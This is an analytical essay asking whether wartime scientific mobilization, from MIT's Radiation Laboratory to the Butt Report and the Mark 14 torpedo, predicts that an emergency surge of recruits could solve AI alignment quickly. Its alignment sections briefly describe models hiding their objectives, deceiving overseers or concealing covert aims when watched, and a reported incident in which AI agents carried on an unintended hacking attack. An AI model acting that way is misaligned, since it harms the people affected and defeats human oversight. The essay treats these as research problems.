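# Disanalogies between wartime scientific mobilization and an AI safety crisis surge

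## What is being compared, and what follows if the comparison holds?

During the Second World War, the British and American governments put thousands of scientists to work on military problems, often outside the fields they had trained in. Nuclear physicists built radar sets that the US Army was asking for within months. Some people who worry about advanced artificial intelligence find this history reassuring. They think that if very powerful AI turns out to be close and nobody yet knows how to make it safe, governments and companies could bring in large numbers of physicists, mathematicians and engineers, who would soon be useful, as their predecessors were in 1940.

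An AI safety surge is a rapid, large increase in the number of people working on AI safety, with the newcomers drawn from other fields during or just before an emergency. Whether a surge would work affects what funders and scientists should do well before then. If outsiders can become productive in months, funders lose little by waiting until the danger is clear, and scientists lose little by staying in their own fields. If outsiders need years, the people who will matter in the crisis have to start long before it. The differences between a surge and wartime scientific mobilization therefore deserve a close look. Many differences are not disanalogies, because a disanalogy must weaken an inference from one case to the other.

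### The wartime mobilization

Britain went to war in September 1939, and its government moved university physicists and mathematicians into radar and codebreaking early on. American scientists organized before their country entered the war. In June 1940 Vannevar Bush, an engineer who ran the Carnegie Institution of Washington, brought President Roosevelt a one-page proposal for a committee of civilian scientists to work on military problems. Roosevelt approved it that month. A year later he enlarged the committee into the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), the civilian agency that ran most American wartime research.

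*The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* (Gross and Sampat, 2022) describes how OSRD grew from eight committee members to a staff of 1,500. OSRD contracted its research out to universities and firms, and by the end had spent over $536 million through more than 2,500 contracts. By October 1941, two months before Pearl Harbor, the work had involved 78 percent of the country's top physicists and 52 percent of its top chemists. Many of the scientists who led it had never done applied research.

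Radar is the best-dated case of newcomers getting results fast. In 1940 an American committee concluded that microwaves could in theory detect aircraft and ships, but that no available source was powerful enough. That September a British mission under Sir Henry Tizard brought one that was, the cavity magnetron. Bush's committee set up a laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to exploit the device, and called it the Radiation Laboratory to disguise its purpose. Its organizers found their core staff at a conference on applied nuclear physics at MIT that fall, according to the history kept by MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which later took on many of the same people. The director, Lee DuBridge, was also a nuclear physicist.

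Work at the Rad Lab began on November 10, 1940, with about twenty scientists. By Lincoln Laboratory's account, they had a primitive system on an MIT roof by December; Gross and Sampat date the rooftop tests to January. Either way, the newcomers took less than three months. In February the Army asked for experimental radar sets for its planes. At its peak the lab employed more than 4,000 people, or 3,500 by Lincoln Laboratory's count.

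People who compare AI with the war rarely mention OSRD, though. They name the Manhattan Project, the Army program that built the atomic bomb and took over OSRD's fission research in May 1943. The bomb was one of many wartime research projects, and Gross and Sampat (2022) write in *Crisis Innovation* that OSRD amounted to "many moonshots pursued all at once." They also accept earlier critics' view that the Manhattan Project may be a model only for specific classes of problem.

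The forecast depends on whether the reference class, the set of past cases used to predict a new one, contains only the bomb or all of OSRD. The bomb was a single enormous success, while OSRD as a whole included dozens of projects that moved at very different speeds. One could also add later programs inspired by the Manhattan Project, such as the Apollo program, the War on Cancer and the American effort to develop COVID-19 vaccines. Choosing only the cases people still talk about invites survivorship bias, the error of judging a whole group by the members that succeeded or were remembered.

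### What an AI safety surge would be

AI safety is the broad effort to keep AI systems from doing serious harm. Alignment, the part that worries people most in this context, means making an AI system pursue the aims its developers or users intend. What counts as alignment is disputed, as the title of *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) indicates. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) gives the common understanding as ensuring that systems act in accordance with human intentions or values, but the two can conflict, since a system can do exactly what a malicious user intends.

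*Manhattan project for aligned AI* (van Merwijk, 2022) gives the most explicit picture of a late surge, though the short post doesn't argue that such a surge is likely or desirable. In its scenario, leading AI scientists take the danger seriously only late. They and the relevant decision-makers then recognize that some laboratory will build artificial general intelligence, or AGI (roughly, AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can), within months or a few years, and that catastrophe is likely without a deliberate effort to prevent it. A project starts with a budget of tens or hundreds of billions of dollars, dozens of the top AI scientists and many more assistants. Everyone involved agrees on what the danger is, and a limited set of concepts, theories and tools gives them a rough roadmap.

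Van Merwijk doubted that the agreement and the roadmap would exist. The post argued that under the conditions of 2022, even very large sums would not have been enough, because researchers had too little shared understanding of the problem. Van Merwijk also did not expect forty highly motivated, well-financed top scientists to solve it in a few years, partly because conceptual work is hard to divide among many people. The post therefore recommended that researchers start early by clarifying the nature of the risk and narrowing down the possible approaches, so that a late project would have something to scale up. This makes the idea of a last-minute Manhattan Project a little odd as a reason to relax. The scenario may also understate how much recruits in a real surge would have to learn, since its recruits are already AI scientists and have much less to learn than a nuclear physicist who takes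 up microwaves.

Some of the scenario has since come about. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes how public attention to AI risk jumped that September, after a researcher left the AI company Anthropic over fears of human extinction and the heads of leading AI companies called for a slowdown. A few months earlier, Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, had told Tom Reed of the *80,000 Hours Podcast* that full superintelligence could arrive in two to three years. One response he described was a last-minute pause of at least a few months, in which developers would shift resources from making models more capable to making them safe. Irving's new nonprofit, Resolution, plans to bring mathematicians, physicists and computer scientists into alignment now, without waiting for a pause. The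 founders of RESI, another nonprofit, come from cryptography and other fields and want to define safety as precisely as cryptographers define security.

Samuel Hammond's proposal, the Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023), is a different kind of thing, and it is easy to confuse with a surge because of the name. Hammond wanted the US government to do five things:

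- coordinate the leading AI companies, which would disclose their plans in confidence and agree on safety protocols;
- build high-security data centers with no connection to outside networks;
- compel the companies to collaborate on safety and alignment research, and to train and test risky models inside secure facilities;
- give academics and other outside scientists a place to study the inner workings of large models;
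- run a computing platform on which the government could train models for its own use.

Research access for outsiders is the only part of Hammond's plan that has much to do with newcomers. He expected it to give them a lot of work, since he called interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a trained model, labor-intensive, and half-jokingly described part of the plan as a jobs program for it. But he mostly uses the wartime comparison to argue for concentrated effort and against a pause. He points out that the Manhattan Project set out to master the atomic weapon rather than slow it down. He grants that the analogy is imperfect, but it hardly needs to be perfect to support that argument.

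Much of the current talk of a new Manhattan Project is even less relevant to the question. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, finds the nuclear comparison everywhere in American AI policy. Her examples include a congressional advisory commission that recommended a Manhattan Project-like program to race for advanced AI, and an energy secretary who called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2." These people want to build the technology, which is a separate matter from whether newly recruited scientists could make it safe. Plans for surge staffing in government are also a separate matter. *Building AI Surge Capacity*, by O'Brien, Williams and colleagues, sets out one such plan, for moving technical experts into federal service during a crisis.

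*A+AI* (2024) suggests that a crash project on AI safety would need many thousands of researchers, perhaps tens of thousands, to have much impact. The Manhattan Project employed about 40,500 people at its peak, excluding construction workers. The paper also cites Kaushik and Korda's objection that "ten thousand researchers have ten thousand different ideas" about what AI safety means, but treats it as a reason to start small rather than give up.

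### The inference and the four conditions

Written out, the reassuring argument runs like this:

1. In the Second World War, scientists recruited from other fields became productive on military problems within months.
2. An AI safety surge would be like the wartime mobilization in the respects that made those recruits productive.
3. Therefore the recruits in an AI safety surge would probably become productive within months too.

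As with any argument from analogy, the conclusion could be false even if both premises were true. How much support it needs depends on what someone wants to do with it. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), Paul Bartha distinguishes two meanings of "plausible": a plausible conclusion may be one that deserves investigation, or one that has some degree of probability. The war record easily shows that a surge is worth planning for. But anyone who proposes to put off safety research because a surge will make up the time needs the conclusion to be highly probable.

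Most of the disagreement is about whether the two cases are alike, and judging that requires an account of what made the wartime recruits productive. The usual explanation names four conditions: a clear goal, fast feedback, transferable knowledge and time to prepare. The Rad Lab had all four. Its goal was to detect ships and aircraft with microwaves, and its staff could test a radar set and quickly see how well it worked. Physicists had understood the transmission and reflection of radio waves since before the war, so the recruits arrived with most of the science they needed, and the British had supplied the missing component. The work was under way more than a year before the United States entered the war.

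*Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project* (Martin and Halina, 2019) gives an overlapping list, though it concerns efforts to build AGI, not to align it. It names five things that the bomb project had and AI lacked: finished basic science, a tightly constrained problem, a rare concentration of experts, unprecedented funding, and urgency from fear of a German bomb. Two of these differences don't apply here, because an emergency supplies the urgency and funding is a premise of van Merwijk's scenario. The finished science and the constrained problem are harder to assume, because a government cannot order them.

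According to a commenter on van Merwijk's post, the two main unknowns for the uranium bomb in 1942 were how much uranium-235 it required and how fast engineers could separate that isotope from ordinary uranium. Dividing the first by the second gave the project's length. Early estimates were off by as much as a factor of ten, so the answer ranged from one year to ten, but people knew which two numbers they needed. Nobody can do the equivalent calculation for alignment. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) quotes Anthropic's view that making advanced AI safe could be anywhere from very easy to impossible, and recommends that a project spend significant time and resources just on finding out how difficult it is.

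The four conditions, however, are only one hypothesis about causes. Gross and Sampat give considerable credit to management. OSRD had an effectively unrestricted budget, little red tape, flexible contracts and constant contact with the officers who would use its devices. One of the historians they draw on explains the Rad Lab's performance partly by its flexible administration and close liaison with the armed services. If good organization was the main cause, a modern government could copy it, and the comparison would be stronger than its critics think. Nobody can test this by rerunning 1940 without the magnetron. James Conant, one of OSRD's leaders, held that the time for basic research is before a crisis and that wartime scientists had to use what was already known. His view is some evidence that existing knowledge mattered, although Gross and Sampat warn that participants' accounts may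 reflect their own policy agendas. Bush, for example, was campaigning for government funding of basic research.

### Which differences count

Any two historical episodes differ in endless ways, so a list of differences proves nothing by itself. Bartha sets out most of the useful philosophical vocabulary for comparing them. The economist John Maynard Keynes called the known similarities between two cases the positive analogy and the known differences the negative analogy. The neutral analogy consists of features of the first case that may or may not have a counterpart in the second. For wartime science and an AI safety surge, urgency and able recruits belong to the positive analogy. Whether a physicist's or a mathematician's training would carry over to alignment still belongs mostly to the neutral analogy, which is one reason people argue about it.

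Counting similarities and differences is a bad way to judge how strong an argument from analogy is. Bartha borrows an example about swans. The relation "has the same color as," applied to swans, has the same logical properties as "is congruent with," applied to line segments. Swans of the same color often gather in groups, but it would be absurd to conclude that congruent line segments do too. The similarity is real, but it has nothing to do with why swans gather.

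Mary Hesse, a philosopher of science, therefore required that the known similarities be causally connected, in the first case, to the feature being carried over, and that the second case not turn out to lack any property essential to that connection. Physicists once modeled heat on the flow of a fluid. On Hesse's account, they had to abandon the model when they found that heat is not conserved, because conservation is central to how fluids behave. Bartha's version ties the test to the particular argument. Spelling out the connection between the similarities and the result in the familiar case shows which features are critical. A disanalogy is critical if the new case is known to lack one of those features, and other differences are not critical, however large they are.

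OSRD's physicists were building weapons and military equipment, and alignment researchers are not. This difference is large but does not matter, because it would weaken the inference only if working on weapons helped newcomers work quickly, and there is no sign of that in OSRD's record. The agency's medical side worked with the same haste when it helped bring penicillin into mass production and tested thousands of compounds against malaria.

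A difference between two cases can strengthen an argument from analogy. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, so perhaps simple life could exist on Mars. The argument is stronger for the Mars of 3.5 billion years ago, which was warmer and so less like Antarctica than Mars is today, because cold works against life. An AI safety surge may have a similar advantage over wartime mobilization. Resolution plans to pair its recruits with AI systems that propose conjectures, search for counterexamples and verify proofs, which the physicists of 1940 did not have.

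One difference that does matter is how people check their work. Bush's committee put the radar laboratory at MIT partly because the ocean and Boston's airport were close by for testing. Someone on the roof could compare the position shown on the radar set with the plane's actual position in the sky. The actual position is the ground truth, the fact a measurement is meant to capture, known independently of that measurement. Alignment researchers want to know what aims a system really pursues, including in situations it has never encountered, and they have no such ground truth to check against. They test the system and score its behavior, using the score as a proxy, a measurable substitute for what they care about.

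Proxies are often good enough if someone can occasionally compare them with the truth and adjust. Hammond suggests using the amount of computing power in a training run as a proxy for the resulting model's risk, because computing power is easy to count. He adds that the threshold might have to come down if someone found a more efficient way to train. People would notice that, because they could see what models trained with less computing power were able to do. With alignment, the comparison may come too late. Irving points out that none of the companies' evidence yet comes from superintelligent systems, and that failures in capability and alignment have very different consequences. When a capability experiment fails, the developers have a weak model and try again, while a serious enough alignment failure may be irreversible. Wartime radar builders could try again when a set missed a plane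 over Boston.

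## Did wartime scientists have a clearer goal than alignment researchers?

A goal can be clear in several ways. People may agree on what they are trying to achieve, they may have a way to check whether they have achieved it, and a single customer, such as an army, may have the authority to accept the result. A project can have one of these without the others. For example, a government can order something that nobody knows how to measure, and scientists can share a goal that nobody has the authority to declare met.

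Airborne radar had all three. The Army was the customer, and the planes over Boston were the check. Penicillin came close, though its customer was a little less unified, since the armed forces took most of the supply while doctors judged whether it worked. Some scientists wanted to synthesize the drug and others wanted to grow more of it from mold, but both camps wanted large amounts of something that cured infections. They could weigh what they had made and see whether patients recovered.

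### The bomb as a constrained problem

People usually have the atomic bomb in mind when they say that wartime scientists knew what they were trying to do. Martin and Halina call the question of how to build one complicated but clear. Physicists knew that enough of the right kind of atom, packed into a small enough space, would explode, so what remained was how to do the packing. That broke down into further questions:

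- how to separate uranium-235 from the much more common uranium-238;
- how to manufacture enough plutonium;
- how to detonate the plutonium, which would not work in the simple uranium design, where two pieces come together to make one large enough to explode.

The Manhattan Project's technical questions were very hard, but people could tell when they had answered one. In the Trinity test of July 1945, the project set off a plutonium device in the New Mexico desert. After that, Martin and Halina write, everyone on the project knew that they had succeeded. The physicists were confident enough in the uranium design that the United States dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima without testing one first. Nobody disputed whom the work was for, either, because the Army ran the project and held everyone to a single goal.

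Martin and Halina contrast this with AGI, where researchers do not agree on how they would recognize success. They point to the study of animal minds, where scientists still argue about what counts as a proper test of intelligence. The lack of an agreed test is at least as much of a problem for making AGI safe.

They add that the Manhattan Project is a straightforward success only if success means what they call "gadget production." The United States used the bombs on civilians over the objections of many of the scientists involved, and an arms race followed that shaped world politics for decades. A group of Chicago physicists had foreseen much of this in the Franck Report, which urged the government not to use the bomb militarily. If the goal had been a safer world, the scientists would have disagreed about how to reach it, and no weapons test could have shown whether they had. The bomb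 project's goal was clear partly because it left the harder questions to someone else. Physicists could do that and still give the Army what it had asked for. It is much less certain that alignment researchers can set aside their harder questions in the same way.

### A wartime goal that nobody could check

The bomb and radar had much clearer goals than some other wartime problems. In 1942, for example, some of Britain's leading scientists quarreled over how far bombing German cities could go toward winning the war. That February the Air Staff, which directed the Royal Air Force, told its bombers to aim mainly at the morale of German civilians, especially industrial workers. The Butt Report, an analysis of aerial photographs, had shown the year before that night bombers mostly failed to hit more precise targets.

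On March 30 Frederick Lindemann (Lord Cherwell), a physicist and Churchill's chief scientific adviser, sent the prime minister a short calculation. From German raids on Hull, Birmingham and other British cities, he estimated that a ton of bombs on a built-up area made 100 to 200 people homeless. A bomber would fly about fourteen missions in its lifetime and carry about three tons on each, or roughly 40 tons in all. Britain expected to build about 10,000 bombers by the middle of 1943. If half their bombs landed on Germany's 58 largest towns, those 200,000 tons would be enough to make 20 to 40 million people homeless. About 22 million people lived in those towns, so Lindemann concluded that most of them would lose their homes and that this would very probably break the spirit of the German people.

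Henry Tizard, who had led the mission that brought the magnetron to America, went through the figures and got a very different answer.

| | Lindemann | Tizard |
|---|---|---|
| Bombers available by mid-1943 | 10,000 | 7,000 |
| Tons of bombs carried to Germany | 400,000 | 200,000 |
| Share landing on built-up areas | 50% | 25% or less |
| Tons landing on built-up areas | 200,000 | 50,000 at most |
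| Damage per town, compared with what German raids had done in Britain | ten times | three or four times |
| Expected result | broken morale | heavy damage, but not decisive |

Tizard cut the tonnage by more than the shortage of planes required because Lindemann had assumed that every bomber would fly until it was destroyed, which would have left Britain with no more bombers at the end than at the start. Patrick Blackett, a physicist who directed operational research for the Navy, thought Lindemann had overestimated the possible results by 600 percent. The multiplication was also flawed, because later bombs would often fall on houses that earlier ones had already wrecked.

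Most of these were ordinary factual disagreements. Factory records would show how many bombers Britain had built, and photographs would show roughly where the bombs had landed. But the argument would have continued even if everyone had accepted Tizard's numbers. In a minute to Lindemann of April 20, 1942, Tizard objected that the policy could not be decisive before mid-1943, though he didn't deny that it would do a lot of damage. Lindemann replied in a letter of April 22 that a campaign based on the lower figures would still be catastrophic for Germany. A bombing campaign can be catastrophic without being decisive, and neither man could say how much destruction would be decisive.

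Wartime officials could agree on an estimate they had no way to check. In an April 2, 1942 minute to Norman Bottomley, J. W. Baker compared Lindemann's estimate of the bombs needed for decisive damage with one by Arthur Tedder, a senior air commander. Baker found only slight differences and agreed that 250,000 tons would be enough. This agreement is weaker support than it looks, because no country had ever surrendered after any amount of bombing, so there was no past case to compare the estimate with.

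The government then asked a judge, John Singleton, what bombing could be expected to achieve in six, twelve and eighteen months. Singleton could not establish what German bombing had done to Britain, even though investigators there could walk the streets and talk to the people affected, so he had no baseline for predicting the effects of bombing Germany. His report was vague enough that the head of the Navy quoted it in support of sending more aircraft to the war at sea, and the head of the Air Force replied that it proved nothing.

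Morale was a poor criterion. Nobody could see it from the air, so people relied on things they could count. When about a thousand bombers attacked Cologne in May, photographs showed heavy damage to around a third of the city, and Arthur Harris, the head of Bomber Command, treated this as proof that bombing could win the war. But ruined buildings are only a proxy for low morale, which is itself only a proxy for progress toward victory. Frightened and miserable people may keep going to work, and in a dictatorship they have little power to make the government surrender. Lindemann had cited signs of strain in Hull, but the full survey of Hull and Birmingham, which came out after he wrote, found anxiety without mass antisocial behavior or any measurable effect on the health of either town. British agencies that estimated the damage to Germany rarely mentioned morale, although it was officially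 a main target.

Postwar evidence mostly contradicted Lindemann's expectation. German war production rose greatly during 1942, and the bombing up to the end of that year had little effect on production or morale. The Germans were more resilient under the much heavier raids that followed than even Tizard had expected. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey's *Summary Report* (1945) nevertheless judged Allied air power decisive in western Europe. That judgment covers the whole British and American air war, which did far more than destroy houses, so it does not show that Lindemann was right about morale. Tizard had also accepted that bombing on a much larger scale could be decisive.

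Churchill had the authority to decide what Bomber Command was for. He rejected Harris's claim that bombers could win the war alone, and gave them the job of weakening Germany before an invasion. But his decision could not settle how bombing affected morale. Whoever accepts a research result in an AI emergency would be in a similar position, because their approval would not show that the result was correct.

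The dispute among Lindemann, Tizard and Blackett is an imperfect test of the case for an AI safety surge, because they were senior advisers arguing over policy, not new recruits with a device to build. Still, it suggests that the war did not give every scientist a clear goal. Radar had one because of the nature of the technology. Scientists of the same caliber got stuck when they had to predict how millions of people they could not examine would react. Finding out what a model's goals really are seems more like that problem than like developing radar.

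### Five assumptions about alignment

People often suggest that we should "solve the alignment problem" before AI systems can take control of human affairs. In *Against the Manhattan project framing of AI alignment*, Friederich and Dung (2026) find that people who talk this way often treat alignment as binary, as a natural kind, as a mainly technical and scientific problem, as realistically achievable, or as clearly operationalizable. They argue that each of these assumptions may be false. Whether wartime scientists had a clearer goal depends partly on how many of these assumptions were true of the bomb.

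The bomb had a nearly binary outcome, since it would either work or fail. The Trinity test could have fizzled and produced a small explosion, but nobody would have mistaken that for a working weapon. Alignment looks more like a matter of degree, since a model can behave as intended in nearly all cases and badly in a few. Gerrit Großmann argues in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* that the few can matter a great deal, because a tiny failure rate adds up over millions of uses and a system that can copy itself can spread a single failure widely. A permanent AI takeover would also be close to binary, but researchers would want to know beforehand how likely it was, which is a matter of degree.

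A natural kind is a category that exists in nature whether or not people find it useful, as gold does. A bomb is an artifact, but it depended on nuclear fission, which works the same way in Chicago and in Berlin. It is hard to find anything similar underneath the word "alignment." Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, distinguish three ideals that researchers pursue under that name:

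- Task reliability, which means that a system does what its developers or users want, such as following instructions or describing an image correctly.
- Social judiciousness, which means that a system, in the setting where people use it, does not create or worsen harmful social trends. A recommendation system that gets as many clicks as its owners hoped for can still fail here by polarizing its users.
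- Takeover avoidance, which means that a very capable system does not work toward outcomes that people would not want, perhaps while hiding its real objective until nobody can interfere.

Jha and colleagues argue that these ideals can conflict. Someone worried about misinformation wants models to make fewer false statements, but someone worried about takeover may object that a model with a more accurate picture of its situation is also better at deceiving its overseers. Training a model not to write down objectionable reasoning may make it more pleasant to use but also teach it to conceal its intentions.

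It is unclear how often such conflicts arise in practice. Jha and colleagues make a conceptual case and leave it to future experiments to test whether reducing false statements makes models better at scheming. They also grant that some work, such as removing dangerous material from training data, serves several ideals at once, so the ideals may conflict less often than the paper's title suggests. But even occasional conflict would give the organizers of a surge a problem that the Rad Lab didn't have, because two teams could both succeed at "alignment" and undo some of each other's work. The broader term "AI safety" doesn't make the goal much clearer. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) consider the simple view that AI safety is whatever research aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, and they argue that people in the field often think and talk in ways that don't fit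 it.

Building the atomic bomb was mainly a technical and scientific problem, separate from the decision whether to use it, in which the scientists had little say. Alignment researchers can't separate technical work from value judgments as easily, because they have to decide what a system should do before they can measure whether it does it. Dung argues in *Values in science and AI alignment research* that even the empirical part of the field depends heavily on value judgments, and that researchers handle this badly. His remedies include openness about those values and public scrutiny. A government can't easily arrange these in a hurry, and the Manhattan Project's secrecy would have ruled them out.

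The most contested of the five is whether alignment is realistically achievable. The physicists of 1942 did not know how long the bomb would take, but they had good reason to think it was possible. Großmann argues that a general solution to alignment is impossible, based partly on the theory of computation. Checking even simple properties of some common neural networks is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case. For systems that can run any program, it can be undecidable whether they satisfy a given alignment requirement on every input, which means that no procedure can always answer correctly.

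These results deserve less weight than they may seem to, because they concern the worst case, and engineers routinely solve particular instances of problems that are intractable in general. Großmann acknowledges this and accepts that developers can meet narrow, well-specified objectives under restricted conditions. His argument rules out only a universal certificate of alignment. A surge could do a lot of good without one, although its organizers would need some other way to decide when they had done enough.

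Operationalizing a goal means stating what observation would count as reaching it, which was easy for the bomb. Alignment is harder to operationalize because, as Großmann points out, intentions are not directly observable and are easy to reconstruct after the fact. He imagines an AI system that invents the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000. Its developers would have been delighted, but if transformers later did severe harm, someone who judged alignment by consequences would have to say that the system had been misaligned all along. Großmann's solution is to fix the target in advance, as courts do in negligence cases when they judge people by what they could have known at the time. That makes a definition of alignment testable, but someone still has to choose the target, and people's values differ and change, partly under the influence of AI.

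The bomb fits the five assumptions reasonably well if we consider only the device itself, but alignment fits none of them well. Friederich and Dung argue that framing alignment as if it did may push public debate and decisions toward developing and deploying AI faster than is responsible. The idea of a late surge carries the same risk, because someone who pictures alignment as a device that a big enough project can build has less reason to slow down before the project exists.

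### Would a narrower goal be enough?

A defender of the surge can accept nearly all of this and reply that an emergency project would only need to reach a much smaller goal than settling what alignment is, such as showing that the next model is not covertly pursuing its own aims. The Manhattan Project narrowed its goal to building a device, so perhaps an AI safety surge could narrow its goal too.

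This reply handles the problem of agreement quite well. People disagree about whose values an AI should follow, but Jha and colleagues observe that almost no one wants an AI takeover. They think researchers who put other ideals first do so because they find a takeover implausible, and a crisis severe enough to cause a surge would presumably change some minds about that. Something close to the narrower goal is already known as intent alignment, which the Effective Altruism Forum post *Intent alignment without moral alignment* defines as getting an AI to try to do what its operator intends. The post separates this from moral alignment, which is working out what people ought to intend, and says that most people who talk about alignment mean intent alignment. A surge could work on intent alignment and leave moral alignment for later.

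People also don't need a complete definition of alignment to recognize a bad failure. Großmann describes an investigation by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, into a hacking incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face. The AI agents had recognized that nobody intended the attack, but they carried on. One of them gave its reasons as "task impossible, peers doing it." People with very different theories of human values could agree that this behavior was misaligned.

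But the narrower goal may not cover enough. A commenter on another forum post, *Why solving alignment is likely a category mistake*, defends the technical meaning of "solving alignment," which leaves out the question of whom the AI should be aligned to, but admits that this meaning is arguably useless. Großmann objects that asking alignment only to prevent catastrophes assumes people can identify the catastrophic risks in advance. He also cites experiments in which organizations of several AI agents, built from models trained to follow a set of ethical principles, reached business goals more effectively than single agents but behaved less ethically. These are good reasons to keep working once the next model is safe, but weaker reasons not to start there. A project with a few months to prevent a disaster can reasonably leave other problems to other people, as long as someone does take them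 up, though that handoff went badly after the Manhattan Project.

Narrowing the goal helps much less with checking whether it has been met. Jha and colleagues distinguish properties people want a system to have from properties they want it not to have, and note that in practice it is often easier to test whether a system does a fixed task well than whether it avoids every way of going wrong. Radar had a fixed task, and a set that detected the plane had done what its builders wanted. Covert aims are something people want a model not to have, and a hundred conversations without a sign of them may mean only that the model had no reason to act on them or knew someone was watching. The hacking incident was easy to judge because the agents had already done it. Researchers have no equally clear observation that would let them declare a model free of covert aims and stop looking.

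In a crisis surge, a company or government under pressure to get an answer by a certain date would want a number, and it could get one by setting a pass rate on a fixed series of audits. The recruits would then have a goal that everyone understood and that someone had the authority to accept, but reaching it might not show that the AI was safe. Bomber Command could count the tons of bombs it dropped and the acres of buildings it ruined, but its commanders still did not know whether German morale was about to break.

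## How quickly did wartime work show its mistakes?

Feedback on an attempt is more useful when it is quick and accurate, and when failure has minor consequences. Radar work met all three conditions, since the Rad Lab's trials over Boston quickly and clearly showed whether a design worked, and a failed flight wasted only a little time and fuel.

Delay matters because people make corrections one after another. Suppose an emergency lasts two years. A team that learns the result of each attempt after two weeks can make 52 corrections, while a team that waits 21 months can make one. If every correction removed a tenth of the remaining error, the fast team would finish with 0.4 percent of its original error and the slow team with 90 percent. The tenth is arbitrary, but whatever the fraction, extra recruits would not help the slow team much, because they could try more designs at once but could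 not build on the results until the 21 months were up.

The codebreakers at Bletchley Park in England had even better feedback than the radar builders. German forces enciphered their radio messages on the Enigma machine, and on most networks the operators changed its settings, or key, every day. When codebreakers thought they had found the day's key, they tried it on an intercepted message to see whether it produced readable German or gibberish. The check took minutes, its result was hard to dispute, and the Germans never learned of the wrong guesses.

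OSRD also tried to get feedback from the battlefield. According to Gross and Sampat, its Office of Field Service sent staff to study problems in the field and help troops use the new devices in combat. Conant thought the basic problem of wartime science was connecting the laboratory, the pilot plant and the factory with each other and with the front. Without that connection, equipment could keep failing for a year or more.

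### What the bomber crews thought they had hit

When Britain began bombing Germany by night in 1940, the main evidence of what the bombers had hit was their crews' reports. The crews were looking down at a blacked-out country, often through cloud, while under fire. The Royal Air Force (RAF) had started the war without a suitable night camera. *Bomber Command in Crisis, 1941–42 Part I* (2015) counts only 13 in December 1940, and 200 by the following September. Even with a camera, the pilot had to fly level over the target while a flash went off, which pilots disliked.

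In July 1941 Lindemann asked to check the crews' claims against the photographs. He gave the job to David Bensusan-Butt, a young economist on his staff, who examined about 650 pictures from 100 raids in June and July and finished on August 18. Butt counted a plane as having reached its target if it came within five miles. The results were dreadful even by this generous standard, which accepted any point in a circle of almost 80 square miles, much of which might be open country.

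| Planes recorded as attacking their target | Share that came within five miles |
|---|---|
| All targets | 1 in 3 |
| French ports | 2 in 3 |
| Germany | 1 in 4 |
| The Ruhr, Germany's main industrial area | 1 in 10 |
| Any target, full moon | 2 in 5 |
| Any target, no moon | 1 in 15 |

RAF commanders had reasonable objections. Charles Portal, the head of the RAF, pointed out that the weather had been poor and that the photographs covered only a tenth of the flights. Crews had taken nearly half of the pictures before or after bombing. One senior officer suspected that squadron commanders gave the cameras to the crews they trusted least, but Harris later said the best crews got them.

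Lindemann told Churchill that the figures were striking enough to act on even if they were inaccurate. He was right, because even if twice as many planes had come within five miles of the target as the figures showed, a third would still have been farther away. Bomber Command's own new research section soon studied the next three months and found that only 15 percent of aircraft had bombed within five miles of the target.

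The Butt Report is encouraging for anyone who hopes to recruit outsiders, since an economist needed only weeks to measure a problem that the professionals had failed to act on. But the professionals already knew something about it. In October 1940 Richard Peirse, then head of Bomber Command, had estimated that between one in three and one in five of his planes found their main target. That December, photographs of two oil plants showed no major damage after nearly 300 bombers had supposedly attacked them. A few weeks later the government nevertheless approved a plan for bombing oil plants that assumed half the planes would find their targets. Bomber Command also studied photographs in April and June 1941, and the results were similarly discouraging. Butt's figures probably had more effect because they went straight to the prime minister.

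Finding the error was also much quicker than fixing it. A radio navigation aid called Gee came into general use in 1942, but it could not guide a crew to a particular factory. According to Canada's official history of its wartime air force, even a good Gee fix only placed a bomber within a roughly diamond-shaped area three to four miles long and half a mile across. After one raid that April, a pilot claimed only that his bombs had fallen on Germany. The RAF also responded by aiming at whole cities, which its crews were more likely to hit, and this led to the dispute over area bombing.

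### The Mark 14 torpedo

American submarines entered the war with a new torpedo, the Mark 14, that ran too deep, sometimes exploded too early and often failed to explode on impact. It had a contact exploder for direct hits and a secret magnetic exploder, which was supposed to detect a ship's magnetic field and go off under the keel, where ships have no armor.

The Navy's Bureau of Ordnance had tested the weapon extensively before the war. *Torpedoes*, a chapter of the bureau's own official history, explains why the tests missed so much. The torpedo controlled its depth by sensing water pressure, but its designers had put the sensor where the pressure on a moving torpedo differed from the pressure at its true depth. The recorder that testers used to check the depth had the same fault, so the two instruments agreed on the wrong depth. Testers occasionally fired torpedoes through nets and looked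 for the holes, but when the nets and the recorder disagreed, they believed the recorder.

Thrift made matters worse because the Navy wanted to recover its practice torpedoes, which cost about $10,000 each. Testers replaced the warhead with a lighter one that let the torpedo float to the surface after its run. As the bureau added explosive to the real warhead, the practice version resembled it less. During exercises, crews also set torpedoes to pass under the target ship to avoid damaging either one, and nobody asked how far under they went. In 1938, torpedoes from one destroyer exercise came up covered in mud from the sea floor, 90 feet down, but the bureau's investigator gave more weight to signs of poor maintenance.

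The magnetic exploder had even less realistic testing. The Naval Submarine League's *A New Perspective* describes two live shots at an old submarine. One worked, in 1926, and the bureau did no more destructive tests before the war. One success in two is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 1 to 99 percent. In 1939, after the exploder had gone off early for no obvious reason, a visiting physicist spent about a week on it. He found four causes and reported that the engineers were not testing it properly. The bureau ordered changes, but they were not enough.

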